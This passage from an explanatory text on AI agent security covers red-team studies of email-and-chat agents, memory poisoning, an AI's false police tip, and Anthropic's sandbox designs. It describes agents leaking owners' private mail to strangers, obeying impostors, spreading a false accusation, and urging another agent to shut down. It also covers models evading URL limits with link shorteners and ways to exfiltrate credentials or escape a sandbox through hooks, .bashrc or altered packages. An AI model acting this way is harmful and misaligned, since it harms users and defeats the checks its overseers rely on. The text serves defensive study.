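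A rollback keeps the model's context, because without a record of what failed, the agent might well try it again. But that context now describes changes that no longer exist, so Planarian gives the harness a note to add to the context, describing the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts.

Planarian also lets agents try several approaches from one statepoint, each in its own copy of the sandbox. This works for local files. If a service offers only compensating actions, Planarian blocks the copies from using it through the proxy, because one attempt's changes would affect the others.

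The largest reported gain was in the video game Mario, where an agent that could return to earlier statepoints scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as one without them. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. Rollback doesn't explain all of the improvement, since agents also scored somewhat higher when Planarian saved statepoints but didn't let them return to any, possibly because saving changed the game's timing.

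Frequent saving with Planarian added little time. It added 1% to the completion time of nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for a version that made a full copy each time. On 16 software build and configuration tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%. On 50 further tasks, where it also had to undo changes to an outside database, it added 3%. The researchers replayed recorded tool calls so that each version did identical work. They did not measure how often users would notice a real mistake in time to undo it.

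So far the researchers have written compensating actions only for SQL databases, and any other service would need its own. The proxy rejects any request it can't make reversible, so an agent that could act only through the proxy couldn't send email at all. Planarian also assumes nobody else is changing the same data. In a live reservation system, a customer might change a booking after the agent edited it, and restoring the old row would erase the customer's change.

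In its current form, Planarian wouldn't have recovered PocketOS's database. The agent contacted Railway with `curl` from the command line, which doesn't pass through an MCP proxy. A rollback would have restored the files in the sandbox but left the production volume deleted. To make the deletion reversible, PocketOS would have had to block every route to Railway except the proxy, and someone would have had to program the proxy to copy a volume before deleting it. Without the copying step, the proxy would have rejected `volumeDelete` as irreversible, and the volume would not have been deleted.

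## Agents with email, chat and lasting memory

Some agents have their own email and chat accounts, so anyone can write to them and they can write back. Copilot, by contrast, could read a stranger's email but couldn't answer it. Many of these agents also keep notes between sessions, so a conversation with a stranger can still affect what the agent does for its owner weeks later. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 talking to six agents of this kind, often trying to break them.

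### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat services, a shell, scheduled tasks and a set of memory files. Four of them, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared a server on the chat service Discord. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another server. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, 20 gigabytes of storage and unrestricted shell access.

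OpenClaw running on a personal computer can by default access all the user's files, credentials and services. The researchers instead sandboxed each agent in its own cloud virtual machine, away from their laptops. The agents still did harm on those machines and through their email and chat accounts.

OpenClaw stores an agent's instructions, personality and long-term memory as text files, and the harness adds the instruction files to the model's context on every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, so anyone who persuades it to change one changes how it behaves in later conversations, including those with its owner.

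After the agents had sent greeting emails to members of the lab, Shapira and colleagues let the researchers talk to the agents freely and encouraged attempts at impersonation, social pressure and hidden instructions. They count at least ten significant security breaches. They describe eleven cases in detail, most of them failures, and five more in which the agents resisted an attack or flagged a suspicious request.

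### Mail for anyone who asked

In one test, the researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner, a designer called Danny, and planted his Social Security number, bank details and medical information in ordinary-looking emails. A researcher whom Danny had never introduced to Jarvis then wrote to it, mentioned Danny by name and made up an urgent deadline. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. But when the researcher asked for a list of recent emails and then for their full text, Jarvis sent them, including the Social Security number and bank account number.

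Under similar pressure, Ash sent a stranger the senders and subjects of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that were unrelated to him.

Jarvis's refusal depended on how the request was worded, when it should have depended on who was asking. Danny could reasonably have asked for any of those emails. The agent used Danny's authority on behalf of someone who had none, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The harness could have prevented this by checking whether the person asking was allowed to use the mailbox, as an MCP server should before it opens a basket. A stranger would fail this check whether they asked for one number or the whole mailbox. However, an agent often has to use the mailbox to answer strangers, for instance to tell a customer when their order shipped. The check would then have to cover individual messages, which is much harder to set up.

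In another case, a researcher told Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret from its owner, Chris. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email, but Ash had no tool for that. After she kept pressing, Ash suggested resetting the email account, asked her to confirm, and then wiped the email set-up from its machine. Chris had to reinstall it. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website. Shapira and colleagues overstate the damage when they write that the agent deleted the owner's entire mail server, since only the local set-up was lost.

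The sender, the recipient and their mail providers all hold copies of an email, and an agent can usually delete only its own. The next day, Ash also published a long account of the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which made even the secret's existence public. Rollback doesn't recall sent messages. A sender can send a correction, but the recipient has already read the original and may have acted on it.

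### Who is writing?

Discord users can change their display name but not their user ID. A researcher whose requests Ash had refused changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again. Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match and refused again.

The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. In that channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the name without checking the ID. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted its memory, its tool settings and its record of the people it had dealt with. It also changed its name and gave the impostor administrative access.

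Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. A safer method would be for the harness to compare the sender's ID with the owner's before it runs a privileged call, because nobody could then persuade the model to skip the check. Either method works only where a service provides a dependable ID, so an agent that takes instructions by email, chat and web form needs one for each.

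Impersonation is more dangerous when the agent can pass the message on. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to pose as Chris, told Ash that a named man was planning to harm him and others, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its full mailing list and others, and within minutes several recipients were asking her about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but failed only because its account was suspended.

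Ash already had the recipients' addresses and sent emails from an account that people in the lab recognised, so the researcher didn't need to find the addresses or earn the recipients' trust. A communication tool therefore lets an attacker exploit people's trust in the agent as well as send text. The lethal trifecta doesn't cover this harm, because the attack spread a false accusation and didn't require leaking private data.

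Doug and Mira did better against an impostor. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that a thief had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents refused to switch their loyalty. They then asked the Discord account whether it was still Andy, and accepted the answer "I am still me, your creator" as proof. The evidence in a reply can be written as a ratio:

P(reply | account is genuine) / P(reply | account is stolen)

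A thief would be about as likely as Andy to give this reply, so it should not have changed the agents' assessment. They reached the right conclusion, but this check would have reassured them just as much if the warning had been true. Phoning Andy would have given them evidence, because someone who had stolen only the Discord and email accounts couldn't have answered the call.

### Attacks that failed

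The agents refused many malicious requests. One researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake system update on Moltbook, with an encoded instruction for other agents to email their identifiers to an outside address. The agent decoded the text, recognized it as an attempt to steal data and refused to post it. It also ignored instructions in an image and rejected more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands.

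Another researcher asked an agent to send her a forged email that appeared to come from her own address, and called it a technical challenge. The agent refused, even after she explained that it was only an exercise and nobody would be hurt.

Jarvis had handed over Danny's bank details but refused to alter them. The researcher said that the account number in an email was wrong and pointed out that Jarvis could edit the record directly because it shared storage with the mail program. Jarvis replied that it would use only the mail program's own interface. Its shell would probably have allowed the edit, so the model's judgement was the main protection in this case.

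Two agents, Doug and Mira, separately received the same request to move a file for someone who wasn't their owner. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira, without being asked, that the requests looked like an attempt to explore their file systems, and Mira agreed to stop fulfilling them. But agents can also spread bad instructions this way, as Ash did when it passed Jarvis a document that an outsider controlled.

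### Failures without a failure rate

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to measure how common they are. One success is enough to prove that an attack can work. A failure rate also needs the number of attempts:

failure rate = successful attacks / attempts

Nobody can calculate the success rate of impersonating the owner from the study, because the researchers didn't record every failed attempt. Several people tried before one of them thought of opening a private channel. One success in 5 attempts would be a rate of 20%, while one in 500 would be 0.2%. Even the correct rate would only show how often attempts succeeded while people were looking for a method, not how reliable the method was once found. It worked again when a researcher used it for the mass email.

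These cases are a poor basis for comparing the two models. Ash, which used Kimi K2.5, was involved in most of the worst cases, while both Claude agents rejected the false Andy, but the agents had different owners and faced different people using different tricks. Doug and Mira used the same model and still gave opposite answers to the same request, so a single trial is weak evidence about either model.

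The set-up was also looser than a careful company would choose, with an early version of OpenClaw and no limits on tools. The study gives designers a list of attack routes to close, such as private channels without an identity check. To estimate how likely an attacker is to get through one of them, designers need repeated trials with a fixed attack, like those of Mellafe Zuvic or Baig and colleagues.

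### An instruction that stays

One researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him, a set of rules for running the Discord server. They kept it in a GitHub Gist, a text file on the web that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in special ways. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the date, it emailed Flux to try to make Flux shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server when asked to enforce it.

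An ordinary prompt injection works only while it is in the context, but with the constitution, the researcher needed one successful conversation and could then change Ash's instructions by editing a web page. Of the four places where state can live, the memory file is on the tool's side, and its contents return to the model's context when the agent reads it. Clearing either the file or the context leaves the other intact. After a researcher complained about her privacy, Ash removed names from its memory file and said that the record was gone, but the names were still in the current conversation.

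Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) study this kind of attack, called memory poisoning, in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. They describe an agent's memory as a store S, a function W that writes part of the context to it, and a function R that retrieves entries relevant to a request:

new S = W(context)

later context = request + R(request)

An agent can save text from a stranger's email through W in one session and retrieve it through R in another, when the email itself is no longer there. The text then looks like something the agent already knows, because current systems have no robust way of tracking where an entry came from. Dash and colleagues find four ways a write can start. The last column of the table applies each one to the invoice company, where a dishonest supplier wants future payments sent to a new bank account.

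| What starts the write | What determines the text | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to remember something | The instruction | Write "remember our new account number" in an invoice |
| A standing rule to save useful facts | The model's judgement | Give the new number as an ordinary fact, with no instruction |
| A full context or the end of a session, when the agent summarises the conversation | The model's summary | Repeat the number so that it seems important |
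| A completed task that the agent saves as a reusable procedure | The model's judgement | Get the new account into the steps of a successful payment |

The fourth may be the most harmful, because a saved procedure directly controls later actions. Some agents also refine their procedures after each use. If a payment to the wrong account goes through without an error, the agent may treat the step as proven and build on it.

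A rough calculation shows why persistence matters. Let p be the chance that the supplier's text gets into memory, r the chance that a later session retrieves and follows it, and N the number of later sessions. The expected number of affected sessions is

p × r × N

If p is 0.5, r is 0.1 and N is 200, one invoice affects ten sessions on average. Without lasting memory, the supplier would have to get the text into the context again each time.

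The value of 0.5 for p is realistic for some agents. Dash and colleagues tested attacks on OpenClaw and on Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, and report an average success rate of 50.46%. They counted an attack as successful if the memory store contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, so the figure doesn't measure how often the agents later did harm. Agents that wrote and read memory more readily were easier to poison.

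*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack that used only ordinary queries. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, the queries got the attacker's text into memory more than 95% of the time, but the attack as a whole succeeded 70% of the time.

### Filtering what goes into memory

Existing filters for prompt injection look for instructions to the model. They can catch "remember our new account number", but Dash and colleagues find that they don't reliably catch text that only states a false fact. A sentence giving a supplier's new account number looks the same whether it is honest or fraudulent, and the agent has good reason to save an honest one.

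Another defence gives each memory entry a trust score and uses only the entries above a threshold:

use entry e if trust(e) ≥ τ

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tests a version of this on agents that work with electronic health records. The defence combines several signals in its scores, looks for suspicious patterns and gives entries less weight as they age. The results depended heavily on the threshold τ. The defence rejected every entry when τ was too strict, which left the agent safe but without a memory, and let subtle attacks through when τ was too lenient.

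*MemPoison* (2026), a set of tests covering several models and memory systems, finds that checking entries before the agent stores them is much less effective when the attack is not a single, openly false entry. An attacker can instead spread the harmful content over several entries that look harmless separately, or write one that has no effect until a certain situation arises.

Ash's constitution would have been hard for any of these filters to catch. The memory file contained only a link, and the "holidays" did not exist when Ash saved it. A filter that followed the link then would have found rules that Ash had helped to write. If Ash had saved a copy of the text instead, the researcher would have had to persuade Ash again for each change. The harness could also record the source of every entry and prevent text from outsiders from authorising an email or a ban. The agent could then remember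 what a supplier wrote without treating it as the owner's decision.

Research on defences has concentrated on a few known attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that work on poisoning through an agent's ordinary tools, such as web search, has lagged, and that nobody has measured how much less useful an agent becomes when a defence blocks that route.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

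An agent can contact someone without an email account. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to submit a tip about an unsolved murder. Nobody had attacked the model. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic was having it generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

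Claude wrote the tip as a witness would, with the line "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip also asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. But the police did not have the transcript, and on a site for tips about murders, even an anonymous message implies that a person saw something.

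The earlier table of eight tools lists the browser as an execution tool, and it mostly loads pages. Pressing "submit" on this page made it a communication tool, though its name, description and permissions stayed the same. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. PocketOS's agent had broken its written rules, whereas here the rules had a gap. Blocking all form submissions in the harness would have kept the tip from leaving Anthropic, but it would also have made many legitimate test tasks fail.

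The police marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Officials didn't explain why it was marked as spam, so it is hard to tell whether a similar tip would be caught again. According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found it in the site's records. Anthropic had discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and notified them nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also objected to an AI system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

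Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups this case with others in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In one, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real form after the copy either failed to load or was closed by the model by accident. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step, but submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases it has found as minimal.

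Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, some of Anthropic's fetch tools limit the length of web addresses, partly to block injection attacks, and several models used free link-shortening services to get around the limit. These services must receive the full address to shorten it, so the workaround also sent it to another company.

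Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If a practice page fails to load, the model can no longer submit the real one, even if nobody remembered to prohibit submitting forms. But evaluations without the internet reveal less about how a model behaves on live websites, and the suspension doesn't cover everyday work inside the company. In one reported case, a researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 outside any evaluation when the model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

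## Sandboxes in three Anthropic products

Cutting off the internet is practical for an evaluation, but customers want agents that can open their files and use online services. Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how the company limits three such products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a coding agent, works directly on a developer's files, and the developer's operating system can enforce limits on its commands. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

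Willison (2026), in a note also titled *How we contain Claude across products*, points out that sandbox products rarely come with documentation this thorough. Without it, users can't tell how far to trust the products. Anthropic also describes several failures, including one in which data got out even though the sandbox worked as designed.

### What a sandbox does to a program's requests

Suppose some code in the invoice company's `run_python` tries to open the user's tax return, start the program `curl`, and send the tax return to a stranger's server. The code can't do any of this by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, processes and network connections. Programmers call such a request a system call. Anthropic's products use five technologies that limit these requests in different ways:

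| Technology | What it is | What happens to a system call |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp | A filter built into Linux | The kernel refuses the types of call that the filter forbids |
| Seatbelt | The sandbox built into macOS | The kernel checks the call against rules about folders and network access |
| bubblewrap | A Linux program that starts another program with a restricted view of the computer | The kernel handles the call, but only for the folders and network that bubblewrap included |
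| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | gVisor handles most calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel |
| Hypervisor | Software that runs virtual machines | A separate kernel inside the virtual machine handles the call, and the hypervisor controls access to the real hardware |

A seccomp filter can block all network connections, but it can't distinguish files by name, because it receives only the memory address where the name is stored. Developers therefore often combine it with a tool that controls access to folders, such as bubblewrap.

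Seatbelt, bubblewrap and seccomp all rely on the computer's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the code out. With gVisor, the code can reach much less of the real kernel. Code that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the channels to the host, to get out. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a separate kernel where possible.

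Stronger isolation usually takes more time. If a sandbox takes s seconds to start and adds c seconds to each system call, a task with n calls takes longer by

s + n × c

A virtual machine has a large s because it has to start a whole operating system, but its own kernel then handles most calls at nearly normal speed. gVisor starts faster but adds more time to each call. This slows a program that opens thousands of small files but hardly affects one that spends a minute on arithmetic. Seatbelt and bubblewrap add little time to startup or to each call. Anthropic ranks its three products in the same order, with a full boot for Cowork, a container start for claude.ai and low delay for Claude Code, but it publishes no timings.

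### The same code in three products

The attempt to send out the tax return goes differently in each product:

| Product | Open the tax return | Start `curl` | Contact the stranger's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Fails, because the container has no access to the user's disk | gVisor starts it inside the container | The request goes through Anthropic's network, which has its own rules |
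| Claude Code with its sandbox on | Reading succeeds; changing the file fails if it is outside the project | It runs under the same limits as the code that started it | The request goes to a proxy, which may block it or ask the user |
| Claude Cowork | Fails unless the file is in a folder that the user selected | The virtual machine's kernel starts it there | The request goes to a proxy, which blocks it unless the server is on the allowlist |

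In claude.ai, the container's files last for only one session. The code never runs on the user's computer, so Anthropic's main task was to protect its own servers and keep customers' containers apart. gVisor and seccomp had already survived years of attacks, and the security review concentrated on the newer software Anthropic had built around them. The account doesn't list the destinations that code in the container is allowed to contact.

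Claude Code can't work this way, because developers want it to use the files and programs already on their computers. Its sandbox restricts commands using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so code can't avoid them by launching `curl` as a separate process. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a command can reach the internet only through a local connection to a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested domain.

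Many developers may be using Claude Code without its sandbox. Anthropic's current documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, says that the sandbox is off until the user turns it on and isn't available on native Windows. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so blocking a folder in the sandbox settings doesn't block it for the file-reading tool. Anthropic's earlier *Sandboxing* says that if the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it.

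Cowork's users are mostly office workers, and Anthropic didn't want to rely on them to judge shell commands. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, files and process list. The only user files it can see are those in the selected folder and Claude's settings folder. Users can make a shared folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last mode would stop an agent from deleting an invoice, but presumably not from overwriting it.

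A folder limit can fail if the folder contains a symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another location. If the software checks only the link's own location before following it, a link in the permitted folder can lead to a file outside it, such as a tax return. Cowork has to check the location the link leads to before allowing access.

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. No component outside the machine could grant an exception, so there was none for an injected instruction to persuade. But when the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside, so Claude can now help the user fix a failed start. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the machine still limits the files and network that the code can use. Those limits do not cover the agent's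 tools outside the machine, and the number of these tools has grown.

### Approvals and the 93% figure

Claude Code began without a sandbox. It could read files freely but asked the user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests pay less attention to each. Its usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of permission requests.

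That figure is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfectly careful user would approve the other 990, a rate of 99%. Someone who approved 93% at random would let through about nine of the ten harmful ones. The useful number is

miss rate = harmful requests approved / harmful requests shown

To measure it, Anthropic would need to know which requests were harmful, perhaps by planting some in a test. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, and NVIDIA's security team warns of the same habit. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may be supervising differently, but this works only if they notice a problem before the command finishes.

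The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Both this figure and the 93% come from the company, and the drop in prompts doesn't measure security, since a setting that approved everything would eliminate prompts entirely. The reduction comes from running commands without asking, which the sandbox makes less dangerous by limiting what those commands can do. Claude Code's sandbox can also run in a mode that still asks about every command, with the same limits on files and network. Users may also read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they do.

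Another way to reduce prompts is to have a model answer them. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that stops about 83% of actions in which the agent goes beyond its task, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 10 in 10,000 commands went beyond the task, the classifier would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones. The two that get through could still do serious damage if nothing else limits them. Anthropic recommends using auto mode alongside a sandbox, not instead of one.

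Training the model also doesn't stop every attack. In a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A sandbox that restricts file access but not network access can still leak data. If code in the sandbox can read an SSH key, a secret file that lets its owner log in to other computers, it can send the key to an attacker.

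Limiting only the network also fails, though less directly. On many computers, a file called `.bashrc` holds commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Code with no network access but free use of the disk could add a command to that file. The next time the user opened a terminal, that command would run outside the sandbox, with the user's network access, and could send the key.

Let R be the files that the sandboxed code can read, W the files it can write, and N the network destinations it can contact. An attacker can get a secret out in at least two ways:

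- **Directly:** the secret is in R, and the attacker can receive data through some destination in N.
- **Later:** W contains a file that some program outside the sandbox will run.

The second way makes N almost irrelevant, because the outside program has its own network access. For the same reason, limits on writing have to protect more than valuable documents. If another program runs commands from a harmless-looking settings file, changing that file can be more dangerous than changing the tax return.

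In its launch post, Anthropic promised that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal the user's SSH keys. The current defaults let sandboxed commands read most of the computer, including the folder where those keys are usually stored and the file with login details for Amazon's cloud service. The commands also inherit any secrets in environment variables, the named values that programs receive when they start. Protecting the keys therefore depends almost entirely on the network limit, and each domain the user adds to the allowlist weakens that limit. Developers can also block access to the credential files, which would keep the keys safe even if the network limit failed.

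OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* defends a similar choice for the company's coding agent, Codex. Compilers and other development tools need files from all over the computer, so many ordinary tasks would fail if commands could read only the project. OpenAI acknowledges that files containing secret keys may also remain readable.

An agent can also set up a delayed escape from inside the project folder, where it must be able to write. In OpenAI's example, the agent changes Prettier, a program that formats code, in the project's folder of installed packages. Developers usually tell Git, which tracks changes to code, to ignore this folder, so the change may not appear when they review the agent's work. If their editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save runs the altered program outside the sandbox. Restricting writes outside the project would not prevent this. OpenAI relies on the model's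 training for such cases, though a developer could also make the package folder read-only after installing what the project needs.

### Credentials on the other side of a proxy

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a token in a file. A proxy can let an agent use a service without ever giving it the token. Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers, does this for GitHub:

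1. Code in the sandbox uses Git to send its changes. It identifies itself with a limited credential that only Anthropic's proxy accepts.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the changes are going to the permitted branch, a separate line of work within the project.
3. The proxy adds the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.
4. GitHub replies, and the sandbox receives the result without the token.

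An attacker who takes over the code in the sandbox can copy at most the limited credential, which does not work on GitHub itself. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a general version of this design for Cloudflare's own sandboxes. A developer writes a short program for a destination such as `github.com`, and the program adds the secret to each outgoing request. It can also log, change or refuse the request.

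The check in the second step matters as much as hiding the token. Suppose PocketOS's agent had worked behind a proxy that added the Railway token to every request addressed to Railway. The agent could still have sent `volumeDelete`, and the proxy would have supplied the authority to carry it out. The token would have been safe and the database gone. In other words, with Scope(c) for everything that a credential c allows,

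reach through the proxy = requests that pass the proxy's check ∩ Scope(c)

If the proxy passes every request, this is Scope(c). Hiding the token still helps, because nobody can use it from another computer or after the session ends. To limit what the agent does during the session, the proxy has to interpret the service's requests well enough to refuse some of them.

To filter web traffic reliably, a proxy has to be able to read it. Most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy that comes with Claude Code's local sandbox doesn't decrypt it, so the proxy sees only the domain name that the program gives it. Code can sometimes exploit this with domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted domain to the proxy but asks for a different one inside the encrypted request. This works if one hosting company serves both domains and forwards the request. Developers can install their own proxy that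 decrypts the traffic, but that proxy can read everything the commands send, including passwords.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. Three involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything.

Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a project's folder when they first open it. The project can also contain a settings file with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. Claude Code read this file during start-up, before it asked about trust, so an attacker could put a malicious hook in a public project. Opening the folder, even just to review a proposed change, would run the attacker's command before the developer could answer.

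The attack exploited the harness and did not require a model to make a mistake. The harness treated a stranger's settings as the user's own because they were on the user's disk. In each case, Anthropic fixed this by loading the project's settings only after the user accepts the folder. Anthropic advises other developers to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet.

The fix depends heavily on the developer's answer when asked whether to trust a project. Hooks still run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so a developer who accepts a malicious project gives its author more access than the agent's own commands would have. People probably accept most folders, since they opened them to work on them. NVIDIA advises blocking an agent from changing configuration files anywhere, which at least prevents it from adding a hook to a project that the user already trusts.

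### A prompt that an employee pasted

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could use an employee to deliver malicious instructions to Claude Code. The researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to run and presented it as ordinary teamwork. The prompt contained routine set-up steps and, among them, instructions to read the file with the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran the prompt. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 further runs.

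That is a rate of 96%, though with so few runs the true rate for this prompt could be as low as 80%. It is weak evidence about other phishing prompts, since the researchers repeated one that had already worked. But a defender can't expect the model to catch this kind of attack reliably. Filters for prompt injection look for text that conflicts with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the text. Anthropic believes a human contractor given these instructions would have done the same.

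Anthropic concludes that only limits outside the model work here. These are a network rule that blocks the outside address and a file rule that blocks access to the credentials. Claude Code's sandbox can enforce both on shell commands, but the developer has to turn it on and then block the credential file, which is readable by default. The network rule can also fail if it asks the user about unfamiliar domains, because an employee who believes that a colleague wrote the prompt may well approve the connection. Companies can prevent this with a setting that refuses every domain outside an administrator's list.

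After the exercise, employees discussed the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat service, until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and might pick up the prompt. The company added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if one did.

### An approved address that accepted stolen files

An outside researcher found a way to get files out of Cowork without leaving its allowlist. The list had to include `api.anthropic.com`, the address that Cowork uses to reach Anthropic's own services. The attack went like this:

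1. The user's folder contains a malicious file with hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions. It reads other files in the folder.
3. It uploads them to Anthropic's file storage service with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy sees that the request is going to `api.anthropic.com` and lets it through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's account, where the attacker can download them.

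The virtual machine's isolation never failed. Claude read only files it was allowed to read and contacted only a permitted address. Keeping the user's credentials outside the machine didn't help either, because the attacker had brought a credential in.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", since an entry makes every function of that domain available to the code. If A is the allowlist and F(d) is everything that the service at domain d will do for anyone who can contact it, with any account, then

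reach through the network = the union of F(d) over every d in A

An allowlist entry is far broader than a capability in Hardy's sense, and the person who adds it often doesn't know everything it permits. Someone who permits `github.com` so that an agent can download a library has also permitted uploads to any GitHub account the agent has a key for. Anthropic's documentation warns about this case.

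To fix Cowork, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to its API. A request now has to satisfy two conditions:

before: destination is in A

after: destination is in A, and the request carries this session's own token

The attacker's key fails the second condition. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch another address for the code, much as EchoLeak went through an approved Microsoft service. The proxy has to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program. But code with full control of the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy, which would be harder if the proxy ran outside.

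The repair is specific to Anthropic's API. Each of the other services on a company's allowlist has its own accounts, uploads and ways to forward data, so someone would have to write a separate check for each. Even a perfect check relies on the service itself being secure, and an attacker may compromise it.

Anthropic's lesson is to be wary of software that a company writes for itself, because its own proxy failed while gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor did not. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* fits this pattern. It reports that the researcher Aonan Guan found two ways around Claude Code's network filter, neither of which is in Anthropic's account. But custom software is hard to avoid here, because gVisor can't determine whose account a file is going to, and someone has to write a component that can.

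### What isolation costs

Claude.ai is the most isolated of the three products and also the least capable. Its code can't change a project on the user's disk or use files it made the day before. In Claude Code, some common tools don't work inside the sandbox, including Docker, which developers use to run containers. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again without one. The prompt then comes back when the user most wants the task to finish, and approving it removes the limits for that command. Administrators can turn this option off, but then every command has to work inside the sandbox or be on a list of exceptions.

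Cowork's virtual machine creates a different problem for companies, many of which run security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious programs and files. The isolation that contains Claude also stops this software from inspecting anything inside the virtual machine, which it can detect only as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If code in the virtual machine uploaded a folder of invoices, the security team might learn of it only from the logs.

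Local MCP servers are probably the largest exception to the boundary, because they run outside it in both desktop products. Anthropic first ran them inside Cowork's virtual machine, where they were hard to audit and broke when the machine updated. Some couldn't run there at all because they needed programs on the user's computer, such as a database. Local servers now run directly on the user's computer, like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

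Suppose a user adds a local MCP server with a tool called `read_file`. Code in the virtual machine still can't open the tax return, but the model can ask the harness to call `read_file`, and the harness adds the contents to the conversation. The agent's reach is then

reach = reach of the virtual machine ∪ reach of each tool outside it

A single tool with broad access can make the virtual machine almost irrelevant to what the agent can read. The virtual machine still prevents the agent's code from damaging the rest of the computer, but the user can no longer assume that only the selected folder is exposed.

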